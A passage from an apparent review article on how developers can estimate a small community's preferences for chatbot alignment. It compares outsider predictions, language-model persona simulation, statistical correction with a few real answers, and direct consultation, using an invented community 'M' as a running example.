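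*PAFO* (2026) observes that a reward model trained on everyone's data tends to learn the majority's preferences, so it trains the model further on the minority's comparisons alone. This moves the model from the majority's preferences towards the minority's, which loosely resembles partial pooling. With only ten raters from M, the model could also learn those ten people's quirks.

All these methods need at least a few judgments from the new person or group. Suh, Jahanparast and colleagues (2025), in *Language Model Fine-Tuning on Scaled Survey Data*, tried to do without any. They trained language models on various American groups' answers to 3,229 Pew survey questions. Given a question and a description of a group, the models predict what share of the group would choose each answer. On OpinionQA, the average distance between their largest model's predictions and the real answers fell from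 0.138 with prompting alone to 0.094 after training. For comparison, the distance was 0.178 when every answer was given an equal share and 0.031 for a new sample of the real respondents. They report that predictions also improved for groups left out of training.

*Distribution Shift Alignment Helps LLMs Simulate Survey Response Distributions* (2025) trains a model on both survey answers and how those answers change from one background to another. It reports that this method needs up to 69% less real survey data than other methods. This fits Kim's finding that a synthetic panel can capture differences between groups even when its overall levels are wrong. However, both projects predict survey answers, and neither tested whether the learned differences carry over to how people judge a chatbot's replies.

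## Asking outsiders to predict the community's judgment

A developer with no ratings or survey answers from M can ask other people what M's members would think, as when the teacher estimated that 30% of them would accept the blunt reply. In this method, called perspective-taking, people predict how a group would judge an item instead of giving their own view, so their answers, unlike opinions, can be right or wrong.

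Some researchers use vicarious annotation, in which outsiders give a single verdict on the group's behalf, such as "offensive to Republicans". Duan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring the Cost-Effectiveness of Perspective Taking in Crowdsourcing Subjective Assessment*, object that this treats the group's members as if they all thought alike. They instead ask what percentage of the group would agree.

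### What political groups expect to offend one another

For *Vicarious Offense and Noise Audit of Offensive Speech Classifiers* (2023), Weerasooriya, Zampieri and colleagues recruited 753 online workers, split fairly evenly among Democrats, Republicans and Independents, to judge 2,310 YouTube comments on news videos from CNN, Fox News and MSNBC. About 20 people judged each comment, including at least six from each political group. They said how offensive they found the comment and how offensive they thought each of the other two groups would find it.

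The table shows how well each group's predictions matched the other group's real answers, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance. For comparison, it also shows how well the predictors' own opinions would have matched those answers.

| Who predicts whom | Prediction, general comments | Own opinion, general comments | Prediction, abortion comments | Own opinion, abortion comments |
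|---|---|---|---|---|
| Republicans predict Democrats | 0.38 | 0.34 | −0.05 | 0.05 |
| Independents predict Democrats | 0.46 | 0.43 | 0.00 | 0.03 |
| Democrats predict Republicans | 0.37 | 0.34 | −0.01 | 0.05 |
| Independents predict Republicans | 0.35 | 0.39 | 0.15 | 0.36 |
| Republicans predict Independents | 0.37 | 0.39 | 0.18 | 0.36 |
| Democrats predict Independents | 0.43 | 0.43 | −0.04 | 0.03 |

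Asking outsiders to predict the community's judgment hardly helped. On general comments, three of the six sets of predictions were slightly better than the predictors' own opinions, two were slightly worse and one was the same. On comments about abortion, all six were worse. Independents matched Republicans' opinions of those comments fairly well when they gave their own opinions, but not when they guessed what Republicans thought.

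Two groups of outsiders often agreed with each other about a third group that both had misjudged. On abortion, Republicans and Independents agreed fairly well about what would offend Democrats (0.57), but neither group predicted Democrats' answers better than chance. A developer who took this agreement as a sign of accuracy would train the model on wrong predictions of what offends Democrats. In the invented example, city and rural raters could similarly agree on a stereotype of M.

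The scores are rough, because the majority view of six or seven people is an unreliable guide to a whole political group. On comments about guns, even the groups' own opinions showed no agreement beyond chance. The ratings may have been noisy, or nearly all the comments may have received the same label, which makes this kind of score uninformative.

Pandita, Weerasooriya and colleagues (2024), in *Rater Cohesion and Quality from a Vicarious Perspective*, reanalysed the same dataset to test whether one group could stand in for another, which would let a project use fewer raters from the second group. They concluded that Independents can approximate the views of both parties. On a similar agreement scale, Independents' predictions about Republicans scored 0.35, which is higher than Democrats' 0.25 but still too low for Independents to replace Republican raters.

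Republicans also agreed with each other slightly more when they predicted Democrats' reactions than when they gave their own. The most popular answer won an average of 85.5% of their votes when they were predicting and 82.4% when they were answering for themselves. If that small difference is real, predictions can make a group look more uniform than its members' own answers would. Pandita and colleagues add that most outsiders don't notice some insults aimed at a marginal group, so no number of outsiders could reliably detect them.

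### Reading an author's emotions

Predicting one person's feelings differs from predicting a group's opinion, but it tests how much a shared background helps. Li, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Can Third-parties Read Our Emotions?*, collected 729 posts from 123 American social media users, who marked the emotions in their own posts, choosing from 27 emotions and "neutral". Three in-group readers, who shared the author's age group, gender and race, then tried to identify the author's emotions in each post. So did three out-group readers, who differed from the author on at least two of those traits, and five language models.

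The researchers took the majority answer from each set of readers and compared it with the author's. F1 combines the other two measures in the table into a single score, where 1 is perfect.

| Readers | Share of the emotions they chose that the author had also chosen | Share of the author's emotions they found | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| In-group people | 38% | 29% | 0.32 |
| Out-group people | 36% | 24% | 0.28 |
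| Language models | 38% | 50% | 0.40 |

In-group readers were only slightly better than out-group readers at identifying authors' emotions. Sharing three broad traits with someone evidently doesn't guarantee understanding them. One author marked the post "Introducing Toki! :) He's a ringneck dove" with love, excitement and optimism, which a reader could hardly have worked out from the words alone. On at least half of the posts, the out-group majority identified none of the emotions the author had chosen.

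The language models did better than people because they found more of the authors' emotions, though the emotions they chose were right only about as often as people's choices. Majority voting may explain part of the gap, since individual readers found more of the authors' emotions than the majority answers did. In-group readers matched or beat the models on grief, sadness and curiosity. When Li and colleagues told the models each author's age, gender and race, the models' scores barely changed. The models date from 2024 or earlier, and all the participants lived in the United States.

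### Estimating a percentage

Duan and colleagues gave outsiders a better-defined task. They chose 120 online comments, half hostile to women and half to men, with equal numbers at low, medium and high levels of predicted toxicity. At least 50 women and 50 men rated how toxic they personally found each comment, and the researchers treated the share of each gender who called it toxic or very toxic as the true figure. Another 258 people then estimated those shares.

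When every answer cost the same, direct answers from the target group gave more accurate estimates than predictions did, however many answers the researchers bought. Predictions varied less than direct answers, but their average was much further from the truth. People underestimated the share of the group that found a comment toxic when most of the group did, and overestimated it for other comments. If the same pattern held for the blunt reply, outsiders would guess that more than 30% of M accept it.

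People were less biased when they predicted their own gender's views. Outsiders' predictions also improved when they estimated figures for women and men together, perhaps because this made them think about how the two groups differ. The developer could therefore ask city raters for separate percentages for the city, the countryside and M.

Outsiders' predictions became worthwhile when members of the target group were expensive to recruit. If one member's answer cost as much as ten outsiders' predictions, and the developer could afford only one member, the outsiders gave a better estimate. On small budgets, combining many outsiders' predictions with answers from one to three members per comment worked best. The researchers estimated each outsider's usual error, separately for toxic and harmless comments, and subtracted it, then used the members' answers to help correct the result. With a large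 budget, members' answers alone were usually best.

### Why more outsiders may not help

Amin, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *From Fallback to Frontline*, break down the error of a group of predictors into three parts:

$$\text{mean squared error} = b^2 + \gamma V + \frac{(1-\gamma)V}{k}$$

Here k is the number of predictors, b is their bias, V is the variance of a single prediction around the predictors' average, and γ is the correlation between any two predictors' remaining errors. Adding predictors shrinks only the last term. The first term stays because the predictors share a bias, and the second stays because people with similar experiences tend to make similar mistakes.

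Suppose city residents guess on average that 50% of M's members accept the blunt reply, so b is 20 percentage points. Suppose their guesses typically differ from that average by 20 points, and γ is 0.25. The typical error is then 28 points for one resident's guess, 23 for the average of ten guesses, and still 22 for the average of a thousand.

Amin and colleagues divide bias further into a mistaken idea of who belongs to the group and a mistake in turning that idea into a number. They argue that in people these two mistakes are often in the same direction. A teacher who mostly meets members of M fluent in the main language may start from those members' 50% acceptance rate, which is 20 points too high. If the teacher also finds the reply harmless and adds 10 points, the total error is 30 points. The squared error is then 900, whereas squaring the two mistakes separately and adding the results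 would give 400 + 100 = 500.

In language models, the two kinds of mistake may arise at different stages of training, so they could partly cancel out. Amin and colleagues looked for evidence of this by comparing models before and after they were tuned to follow instructions. For Google's Gemma 3 with 12 billion parameters, tuning raised the average bias from about 1 point to 10 but cut the variance by a factor of more than 30. Overall, single predictions from tuned models were more accurate. The researchers call this only soft evidence for their theory, since the comparison cannot separate the two sources of bias.

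### Language models as outsiders

Amin and colleagues had language models predict, for each of Duan's 120 comments, the percentage of women, men or non-binary people who would call it toxic. This differs from persona prompting, in which a model answers as if it belonged to the group. The researchers also recruited 97 non-binary participants to extend the human data. They had at least 50 direct answers per comment from women and from men, but only about 15 from non-binary people, so the true percentages for that group are much less certain.

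For all three groups, a single prediction from a GPT model was more accurate than a single person's prediction. One model's prediction of women's judgments was about as accurate as the average of three to five women's own answers. That is a modest result, because one woman's yes-or-no answer is a poor estimate of a percentage, and even the average of five has a typical error of 22 points when women are evenly split.

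Accuracy varied widely between models, and some did worse than people. Larger models were generally more accurate. Asking one model repeatedly helped little because its answers hardly varied. Combining models from different companies reduced errors modestly, but the combination was often less accurate than the best single model.

People were less accurate at predicting the judgments of a gender other than their own, especially when women predicted men's judgments. The model's error varied less across groups. These results fit the theory that people's mistakes about outsiders reinforce each other, but don't rule out other explanations, such as women knowing less about men's opinions of these comments.

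To test how well models predict the judgments of smaller groups, the researchers used DICES-350, a dataset of chatbot conversations with more than 100 safety ratings each. When the target narrowed from college-educated people to college-educated women, and then to college-educated Black or Latino women, error increased in all 16 models tested. Errors were also generally larger for less common groups, for instance larger for Black raters than for White raters.

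Several models, however, became more accurate when the target narrowed from Generation Z to Generation Z men, and then to those men with at most a high school education. Amin and colleagues suggest that training text may cover these young men well. Accuracy probably depends on how much a model has learned about a group, which the group's size and definition only partly indicate. A small language minority with little writing online would be difficult for a model to predict.

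### Can the model tell two groups apart?

A model can predict a group's judgments fairly accurately without knowing anything specific about the group. If most people judge a comment similarly, a good guess about the general public will also be a good guess about non-binary people. Amin and colleagues therefore calculated the actual difference between two groups' judgments of each comment and tested whether predictors could anticipate it. A predictor who always gave both groups the same percentage would show no ability to anticipate these differences, however accurate the percentages were.

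| Predictor | Correlation with real differences, women and men | Correlation with real differences, men and non-binary people |
|---|---|---|
| People predicting their own group | 0.27 | 0.31 |
| Qwen3 32B with reasoning | 0.31 | 0.07 |
| DeepSeek-R1 32B | 0.17 | 0.05 |

A correlation of 1 means that predictions tracked the differences perfectly, and 0 means that they did not track them at all. People and the best models did about equally well at predicting differences between women and men. People did better than most models at predicting differences between men and non-binary people, and only GPT-5.1 with low or moderate reasoning came close to them. People also predicted the direction of the difference correctly for 68% of comments.

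The evidence for this human advantage is moderate. Amin and colleagues compared people with 19 models, so one or two gaps could have looked significant by chance, and the true figures are imprecise because each comment had only 15 non-binary raters. People's correlation of 0.31 is also weak. Still, the result concerns how a community's judgments differ from everyone else's, which is what the developer wants to know about M.

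### How reasoning can make a prediction worse

Many language models have a reasoning mode, in which they write out intermediate steps before answering. Using this mode made some predictions less accurate. Amin and colleagues read samples of these steps and found that the models tended to drift from estimating how many people would call a comment toxic to judging whether it met the definition of toxicity.

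Qwen3 32B predicted that 42% of non-binary people would find a comment saying that men are trash toxic, reasoning that they were not its target. The real figure was 89%. The model's reasoning was plausible, but the raters had apparently reacted to the comment's general hostility.

Reasoning tended to lower the models' estimates, which improved accuracy only when the estimates had been too high. On average, 63% of non-binary raters found a comment toxic. Without reasoning, the smaller Qwen3 8B predicted 79%, so a lower estimate brought it closer to the actual figure. Qwen3 32B started at 61% and GPT-5.4 nano at 59%, and reasoning moved both further below 63%.

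Changes to the prompt also had unpredictable effects. Definitions of toxicity generally made the open GPT models more accurate, but adding three comments with their true percentages made GPT-5.1 less accurate. A developer needs some answers from M's members to tell which prompt or reasoning setting suits M.

### How many members a prediction is worth

A simple calculation compares a stand-in with real members of the group. If a share p of M accepts a reply and the developer asks k randomly chosen members, the mean squared error of their average is p(1 − p)/k. A stand-in that always gives the same answer has negligible variance, so its mean squared error is just its squared bias, b². The two are equally accurate when

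$$\frac{p(1-p)}{k} = b^2, \qquad \text{so} \qquad k = \frac{p(1-p)}{b^2}$$

For the blunt reply, p is 0.3 and p(1 − p) is 0.21.

| Stand-in's error for M | Number of members who would be equally accurate |
|---|---|
| 5 percentage points | 84 |
| 10 percentage points | 21 |
| 20 percentage points | 5.25 |
| 30 percentage points | 2.3 |

On average, asking three members therefore gives a better estimate than a stand-in that is off by 30 points. In pool B, merging M with the rural majority and partial pooling are both off by that much, since each puts M's acceptance rate at 60%. But about one time in five, at least two of the three members would accept the reply, and their acceptance rate would be further from the truth than 60% is.

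Those members must also be a random sample. If all of them were fluent in the main language, their average would tend towards 50%. The developer would then need six of them to be more accurate than the stand-in that is off by 30 points, and no number of them would be more accurate than a stand-in that is off by 10.

The developer doesn't know either of the formula's two inputs, p and the stand-in's bias. Not knowing p matters little, because p(1 − p) is never more than 0.25, so 25 members are enough to match any stand-in that is off by 10 points. Not knowing the bias is a much bigger problem, because the developer can measure it only by asking some of M's members.

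A developer who has asked enough members to measure the stand-in's bias reliably on a single reply no longer needs the stand-in for that reply. The members' average becomes as accurate as the stand-in when the average's typical error equals the stand-in's bias, and measuring the bias reliably requires a smaller error than that. With 21 members, for instance, a 10-point gap between their average and the stand-in's figure could easily be chance.

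Testing the stand-in on many replies is more useful. The same ten raters from M judged every reply in pool A, so the developer could compare their answers with the stand-in's predictions across, say, 100 replies. If M's true acceptance rate were 30% for every reply, chance alone would produce an average squared gap of 0.021 between the raters' acceptance rate and the prediction. If the observed average were 0.061, the remaining 0.04 would be due to the stand-in's own error, typically about 20 percentage points.

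The developer should use squared gaps here because errors in opposite directions can cancel out in an ordinary average. A stand-in that is 20 points too high on half of the replies and 20 points too low on the rest has an average bias of zero. The ten raters may also share views that are unusual in M, and more replies would not correct for that.

Pool B doesn't allow even this test. The developer could check the stand-in's predictions about the rural majority, but a good result would not show that its predictions about M are accurate. Amin and colleagues found that accuracy fell for rarer groups, so there is reason to expect a larger error for M.

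### What an average leaves out

Outsiders who perfectly predict M's average rating may still know little about how much its members disagree. If M's members rate a reply from 0 to 100 and the average is 50, all of them may find it mediocre, or half may love it and half hate it. A developer would treat these cases differently, because offering two styles of reply might make sense only in the second.

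A percentage of yes-or-no answers shows how divided M is, but not who disagrees. The teacher's estimate of 30% is correct, but it doesn't show that M's fluent members are more likely than the others to accept the blunt reply. A chatbot could use that difference by being gentler with people who write to it in M's language. Amin and colleagues chose to predict averages as a first step and acknowledge that representing the range of views within a group requires more.

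They also warn that a model's consistency can be a problem when its estimate is wrong. Ten city residents would probably give the developer ten different guesses about M, which would suggest they were unsure. A language model might give nearly the same figure every time, and a developer could easily mistake this for knowledge. Neither Duan's team nor Amin's proposes to stop asking members. Amin and colleagues add that in high-stakes decisions, direct participation by the people affected may matter more than the most accurate estimate of their views.

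## Having a language model answer as the community

In persona prompting, the developer tells a language model to answer as a member of a named group, for example "Imagine you are a member of M". The model makes the judgment itself, whereas the models in Amin and colleagues' study estimated a percentage. The developer can vary the age, sex and education in the prompt, collect a thousand simulated answers overnight and count them as if they came from a survey. Kim's synthetic panels also consisted of invented people.

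Nobody from M has answered in pool B, but the model will answer for them. It will do the same for a group that hardly appears in its training text, so getting an answer from the model does not show that it has filled the gap in pool B.

### Scoring a simulation against real answers

Researchers test a simulation by comparing its answers with real ones from the same group. For ratings on a scale, many use Santurkar and colleagues' alignment score, which depends on how many steps the answers would have to shift. That distance is called earth mover's distance (EMD), and researchers can calculate it from running totals:

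$$\text{EMD} = \sum_{k=1}^{K-1} \left| P_k - Q_k \right|$$

K is the number of points on the scale, and P and Q are the shares of simulated and real ratings at or below point k. As before, the score is 1 − EMD/(K − 1), so 1 is a perfect match.

*LLM-as-a-Demographic* (Occhipinti, Piergentili and Guerini, 2026) gives the example of a Reddit comment that attacks laws about women's bodies. Four women rated how offensive it was, from 1 (not at all) to 5 (very). The researchers told Meta's Llama 70B to answer as a woman and recorded the probability it gave to each rating.

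| Rating | Women | Model | Women, running total | Model, running total | Gap between totals |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 84% | 50% | 84% | 34 points |
| 2 | 0% | 13% | 50% | 97% | 47 points |
| 3 | 25% | 2% | 75% | 99% | 24 points |
| 4 | 0% | 1% | 75% | 100% | 25 points |
| 5 | 25% | 0% | 100% | 100% | 0 points |

The gaps add up to 130 points, or 1.3 steps, so the score is 1 − 1.3/4, or about 0.67. The women disagreed sharply, but the model gave almost no probability to the two highest ratings. Four men also rated the comment, and all chose 2 or 3. Their average was 2.5, the same as the women's, so comparing averages would have missed the difference between the two groups. Ratings from four women are too few to show what women in general think, so the researchers averaged the scores over thousands of texts.

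### What personas do to a model's ratings

Occhipinti and colleagues tested 23 open models on rating the intimacy of tweets, the offensiveness of Reddit comments and the politeness of work emails. The human data consisted of 43,402 ratings by 971 people. Eleven models were base models, trained only to predict text. The other 12 were instruction-tuned, which means they were further trained to follow requests, as chatbots do.

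Without a persona, the models matched White and college-educated raters best. The average score for White raters was 0.089 higher than for Black raters with base models and 0.047 higher with instruction-tuned models. On a five-point scale, a 0.089 gap is equivalent to moving more than a third of the ratings by one step. Scores for men and women differed by less than 0.01.

Adding a persona improved 10 of the 11 base models. Among the 12 instruction-tuned models, it helped five, hurt five and made no difference to two, so the average effect was close to zero. Personas moved the tuned models slightly closer to White raters and men, but further from Asian raters, women and, most of all, Black raters, for whom the score fell by 0.033. The largest drops were on offensiveness, at 0.074 for Black raters and 0.087 for Black women. Telling a tuned model to answer as a Black woman would therefore have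 made its answers match Black women's ratings less closely.

The next table shows what went wrong. On a scale from 0 to 1, it compares each group's real difference from the average rater with the change the persona produced in the tuned models.

| Task and group | Real difference | Change produced by the persona |
|---|---|---|
| Offensiveness, Black raters | +0.052 | +0.080 |
| Offensiveness, women | +0.003 | +0.039 |
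| Politeness, Asian raters | −0.027 | +0.029 |
| Politeness, Black raters | +0.028 | +0.003 |

The models exaggerated a real difference for Black raters, produced one for women where none existed, and shifted their ratings in the wrong direction for Asian raters. Personas improved the match on politeness, but mostly because the models without personas had rated all the emails as less polite than people did, and almost any persona raised their ratings. Only five of the 11 personas changed the politeness ratings in the direction of the group's real difference.

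"Majority" and "minority" are rough labels for the groups that gained and lost, since personas with only a high-school education gained and those with a graduate degree lost. Each text had only about six raters, so each group's ratings of it were sparse, but the ranking of the groups mostly held when the researchers allowed for this. Larger models matched people better overall, but personas helped them no more than they helped smaller models.

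Brown, Atreja and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating how LLM annotations represent diverse views on contentious topics*, found much less cause for concern. They tested three models, all now superseded. The probability that a model agreed with a rater stayed between 46% and 55% whatever the rater's gender, race or education, and depended far more on how much people disagreed about the text. The models agreed more with White raters on offensiveness and politeness, but more with non-White raters on one set of toxicity labels. However, the study put all non-White raters in one category, which could hide differences between Black and Asian raters. It also tested the models without personas, so it does not show that personas are safe.

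Which groups a simulation represents poorly may depend on the model and the topic, according to earlier research on "machine bias" cited in *Population Fidelity* (2026). *The conditional superiority of fast silicon sampling* (2026) cites a study in Singapore in which simulations were more accurate for young, male, Chinese and Christian personas, and much less accurate for Malay people aged 35 to 44. A developer therefore can't assume that a model that simulates one minority well will also simulate M well.

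### Acting as a member or estimating a share

In Occhipinti and colleagues' study, personas helped the base models with every group reported, so instruction tuning may be a source of the uneven effects. But base models are not simply better stand-ins, because without personas the tuned models scored 0.077 higher than the base models.

Grief-Albert, Bo and colleagues (2026) suggest in *Emulate or Estimate?* that base and tuned models suit different tasks. The study compared three pairs of them on 59 economic questions from a Pew survey. In one test, the models answered as individual members of a group, such as Republicans or Protestants. In the other, they estimated what share of the group would choose each answer. For the largest pair, the table gives the share of answers that would have to change to match the real ones.

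| Model | Answering as members | Estimating shares |
|---|---|---|
| Olmo 32B, base | 27% | 22% |
| Olmo 32B, instruction-tuned | 43% | 19% |

When the tuned model acted as a member, its error was higher than the 27% that would have come from assuming every answer was equally common. The tuned models also roughly doubled the real differences between groups, while the base models shrank them to about 70% of their true size. In the invented example, M's acceptance rate is 30 points below the rural majority's 60%. A model that doubled this gap would put M's rate at 0%, and one that shrank the gap to 70% of its size would put it at 39%.

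Most chatbots are instruction-tuned, so a developer who uses one should probably ask it to estimate what percentage of the community holds a view, instead of asking it to answer as the community. The survey covered only economics, and its groups were large and often written about, so the exact figures may not apply to M.

### Representational harm

A simulation can also do harm by how it portrays a group, even if its percentages are right. Wang, Morgenstern and Dickerson (2024), in *Large language models that replace human participants can harmfully misportray and flatten*, argue that two features of ordinary training make this likely. First, online text rarely states who wrote it, and a phrase such as "a blind person" often comes from someone who isn't blind, so a model told to answer as a blind person may reproduce outsiders' descriptions. Second, training rewards a model for predicting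 the most probable words, which favours a group's most common view.

To test the first claim, Wang and colleagues asked the same questions of three groups. Members of a group answered for themselves, outsiders answered as they imagined a member would, and four language models answered in the persona of a member. The whole project involved 3,200 participants and 16 identities. The researchers used six similarity measures to see whether each model's answers were closer to the members' or to the outsiders'.

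Asked what it is like to belong to a particular group in American society, the models gave answers significantly closer to outsiders' imitations than to members' own answers in 18 of 24 comparisons for people with impaired vision, 16 for non-binary people and 23 for White people. Wang and colleagues suggest that White people seldom mention being White, so other people write much of the text that mentions it. On two further questions where identity is relevant, including one about immigration, the models were closer to the imitations in 27 of 48 comparisons for people with impaired vision and 32 for non-binary people, but only 15 for White people. Answering the immigration question as a person with impaired vision, GPT-4 dwelt on being unable to see pictures of crowds at the border.

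They found no such effect on more constrained tasks, such as judging toxicity. Ratings alone may therefore reflect an outsider's view less than written answers do, although Occhipinti and colleagues show that personas can distort ratings too. All four models are from 2023 and long outdated. Wang and colleagues expect the problem to persist in newer models trained the same way, but make no claim about other methods, such as training on text labelled with its author's identity.

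Representational harm comes from portraying a group falsely, as a stereotype or as more uniform than it is. Wang and colleagues connect it to a long history of people speaking for others. Autistic people, for example, have often wanted accommodations and less stigma, while relatives and carers who spoke for them pressed for medical treatment. Designers who rely on a simulation could repeat this mistake without meeting the people concerned.

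A model that gave every member of M a 30% chance of accepting the blunt reply would match the overall acceptance rate but miss the difference between fluent members and others. It might also generate explanations that attribute every rejection to reverence for elders, when many members found the reply unhelpful. A chatbot trained on those explanations would repeat them to M's members and everyone else.

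Simulated people tend to vary too little. *Distribution-First Population Simulation* (2026) cites a large study in which simulated "twins" of real people varied less than the people themselves on 154 of 164 outcomes. In *Silicon Samples Match the Answers but Not the Respondents*, Kumagae and Kaneko (2026) treated each person's answers to 100 survey questions as a single profile and measured how far each real person was from the most similar simulated one. For the real people whom the simulation covered worst, that distance was 20–37% greater than the equivalent distance between real people.

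In the main tests, all six models covered real people less well than a program that picked each answer independently, using the group's real percentages. Using stronger models such as GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, or giving a model all its earlier answers, sometimes closed that gap. No setting matched a statistical method that also reproduced how answers to different questions correlate, though that method had the advantage of real data from the same people.

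Wang and colleagues accept that simulation may be useful for pilot studies or where the material would distress participants. Using names associated with a group instead of its label, or making a model's output more random, reduced the problems but did not remove them.

### Better results from better methods

A single persona is the crudest simulation of a community. *Demographic Pluralism* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) presents a method meant to represent disagreement within each group. For a question about a country, a language model first chooses which traits matter, such as religion or education. The method then builds groups from public population figures, writes several perspectives for each group, predicts a set of answers from each perspective and averages the results. It needs no survey answers from the country.

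Wu and colleagues tested it on 28,763 combinations of question and country, covering 131 countries. Depending on the model and the set of questions, its error was 8.4–26.4% lower than that of Modular Pluralism, an earlier method that uses models trained on text from broad communities. It also had the lowest error in countries at every level of wealth and development, including the poorest, where surveys are scarcest. They then checked its predictions for groups within countries, using individual survey records that covered 79% of the groups. Writing several perspectives per group, rather than just one, reduced the error for these groups by about 30%.

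This is useful evidence that simulations need not treat a group as uniform. All the models were small, and newer ones have since overtaken them. However, the method would have particular trouble with M. It estimates the share of people with a combination of traits by multiplying the shares for each trait. If M were 5% of the region and people over 60 were 20%, it would put M's elders at 1% of the region, whatever M's actual age distribution. A language model also removes combinations it rates as implausible, and Wu and colleagues warn that this could delete real minorities. They say the results should not replace surveys or consultation with the people affected.

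A developer could instead give a model a record of how the community talks. *CommunityBench* (Lin and Wei, 2026) is a test built from 6,919 Reddit communities that uses votes on comments as a sign of what each community prefers. Given a profile of a community and about four comments, the best of 17 models picked the community's favourite 40% of the time, compared with roughly 25% by guessing. Models did better when they saw the community's conversations instead of a summary, and worse on communities with few subscribers.

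The models were much better at recognising a community than at predicting its preferences. GPT-4o correctly identified the community 84% of the time but picked its favourite comment only 39% of the time. It identified communities almost as well without seeing the votes, so it probably recognised most of them from the topic of conversation. Newer models have since replaced the ones tested, and a Reddit vote can come from a passer-by who does not share the community's outlook. Still, if M's members have a public forum, a model that reads it would have better evidence about their manners than one given only M's name.

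Another option is to learn how a model's estimates usually go wrong and correct for those errors. Kambhatla, Gautam and colleagues (2025), in *Improving the Distributional Alignment of LLMs using Supervision*, compared 15 models' answers with real survey results and fitted a formula that converts simulated shares into more realistic ones. This improved the match by an average of 16.3 points on a 100-point scale. The gain was only about 5 points when the models had estimated percentages directly, because those estimates were better to begin with.

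One to ten real examples were often enough, but each example was a whole group's answers to a question, which take a survey to collect. The formula also raised scores for some groups and lowered them for others. In a survey about science and health, the average score rose from 81 to 89 for western Africa and fell from 86 to 84 for northern Europe. The models, such as Claude 3.5, are well out of date.

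### Tests on models from 2026

Current models are clearly better at estimating how large groups answer surveys. In *What Is a Simulated Respondent Worth?* (2026), researchers gave Claude Fable 5.2 a survey's overall result and had it predict the answers of 20 groups within the population. Its predictions were as accurate as answers from about 163 real respondents. On an evenly divided yes-or-no question, a sample that size would typically be off by about 4 percentage points.

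Fable 5.2 may be less accurate about M, so the developer still has reason to worry about the estimate. The groups in the survey included those defined by sex, age, education and party, and a model can be trained on a great deal of text about such groups. The overall survey result also included the groups' own answers, whereas pool B's overall result includes none from M.

Models from 2026 are less impressive at predicting how groups differ. In *Using AI to Simulate the Behaviour of European Populations*, Imam (2026) gave national survey results to Claude Opus 5 and Opus 5.5 and had them predict the answers of particular groups. The models correctly predicted whether a group was above or below the national figure 79–83% of the time, counting a prediction of no difference as half right. A simple statistical model based on each group's past differences scored 77%, and Imam's own model, which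 Imam's company uses in a commercial product, scored 84%. Knowing the direction would be of limited use for M anyway, because the regional acceptance rate is 70.5%, so estimates of 5% and 60% for M would both count as correct.

Personas remain unreliable in recent models. In *Multi-Perspective LLM Annotations for Valid Analyses in Subjective Tasks*, Mehrotra, Visokay and Gligorić (2026) tested eight models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, on ratings of politeness and offensiveness. Results varied more with personas than with the other prompts, and personas were often the worst option. When GPT-5.2 rated offensiveness for people over 50, its average error was 28.4 percentage points with a persona and 27.9 without one. Newer models have since replaced these three, but the results don't suggest that greater general ability had fixed the problem.

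### Correcting a simulation with real answers

A few real answers can show how far a simulation is off, and the developer can then subtract the error. This is called rectification. A common version, prediction-powered inference, uses this formula:

$$\hat{\theta} = \bar{f}_{\text{all}} + \left(\bar{y} - \bar{f}_{\text{asked}}\right)$$

The first term is the model's average prediction for the whole group. In the brackets, ȳ is the average answer of the people the developer asked, and the last term is the model's average prediction for those same people.

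Suppose that six of M's ten raters in pool A are fluent in the main language, although only a third of M's members are. The model predicts that 70% of fluent members and 40% of the others would accept the blunt reply, which is 20 points too high for both groups. Its average prediction is 58% for the ten raters and 50% for M as a whole. Only 40% of the raters actually accept the reply, 18 points below the prediction, so the developer subtracts 18 points from 50% and gets 32%. That is closer to the true 30% than the raters' 40% or the model's 50%. Rectification removes most of the model's error about M's overall tolerance for bluntness and keeps its correct prediction of how fluency affects that tolerance.

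Krsteski, Russo and colleagues (2026), in *Valid Survey Simulations with Limited Human Data*, tested rectification on two surveys about nutrition, politics and economics. Simulation alone produced biases of 24–86%, and rectification reduced them to below 5%. They also found that a developer with few human answers should use most of them for rectification rather than training the model.

However, the simulation increased the effective sample size by at most 14%, so M's ten raters would provide about as much information as 11 raters without it. Rectification makes a simulation safe to use mainly by relying on the real answers, and with so few of them, the estimate for M would remain very uncertain.

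Mehrotra and colleagues developed perspective-driven inference, a method for deciding whose ratings to collect. The developer first has a language model rate everything and collects a batch of human ratings at random. A second program learns from this batch which groups' ratings the language model predicts worst. The developer then collects more ratings from those groups, updates the program after each batch, and uses all the human ratings to correct the language model's estimates.

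With 200 human ratings per trial, the method collected about 26 offensiveness ratings from people over 50, compared with 22 under random selection. The average error for this group was 5.2 points, slightly below the 5.6 points from ordinary rectification and far below the 28.4 points from personas alone. But this focus on older raters raised the average error across all age groups from 3.9 points to 6.0. The method also does not always favour minorities. In the same task, it collected about 7 ratings from Black raters, compared with 9 under random selection.

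### Why an absent group's error stays unknown

Both methods need answers from M to correct an estimate for M. In rectification, the term in brackets is the difference between real and simulated answers, and pool B has no real answers from M. Perspective-driven inference weights each rating according to the chance of collecting it. If the developer cannot recruit anyone from M, that chance is zero, and the formula fails for the same reason as post-stratification. *Using AI Predictions to Augment Rather Than Replace Surveys* (2026) makes the general point that a correction is valid only if it rests on human responses.

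The developer could use the correction from other groups, but this assumes that the model makes the same mistake about M. Suppose a model predicts 90% acceptance for the city majority and 70% for the rural majority, each 10 points too high, and 5% for M because it exaggerates M's love of courtesy. Subtracting 10 points from every estimate fixes the first two but gives M an acceptance rate of −5%, which the developer would at least recognize as impossible. If the model had predicted 20% for M, the same correction would have produced a believable 10%, twice as far from the truth as the original estimate.

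## Asking the community itself on a small budget

The developer needs answers from M's members to check any estimate about M, but may not need many. Three recent projects consulted communities through groups of 44, 19 and 15 people. The developer has to recruit members, choose the questions, collect judgments and reasons, turn these into rules or training data, and take the result back to the members for correction. At each step, the cheaper choice tends to give the community less control.

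### Recruiting members

A large national panel is a poor way to reach a small community. *Collective Constitutional AI* (Huang, Liao and colleagues, 2024) describes how Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, an organisation that promotes public involvement in AI, asked 1,002 American adults to propose and vote on rules for a chatbot. The panel roughly matched the adult population by age, gender, income and region. A community that makes up one in a thousand American adults has about a quarter of a million members, but a random panel of this size would include one of them on average, and none 37% of the time.

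The survey company's tools also could not balance the panel by race. The researchers admitted only people who had recently read about generative AI and discussed it with friends or family, because pilots without this filter had attracted a lot of spam. In M, the same filter would probably exclude many members who don't speak the region's main language.

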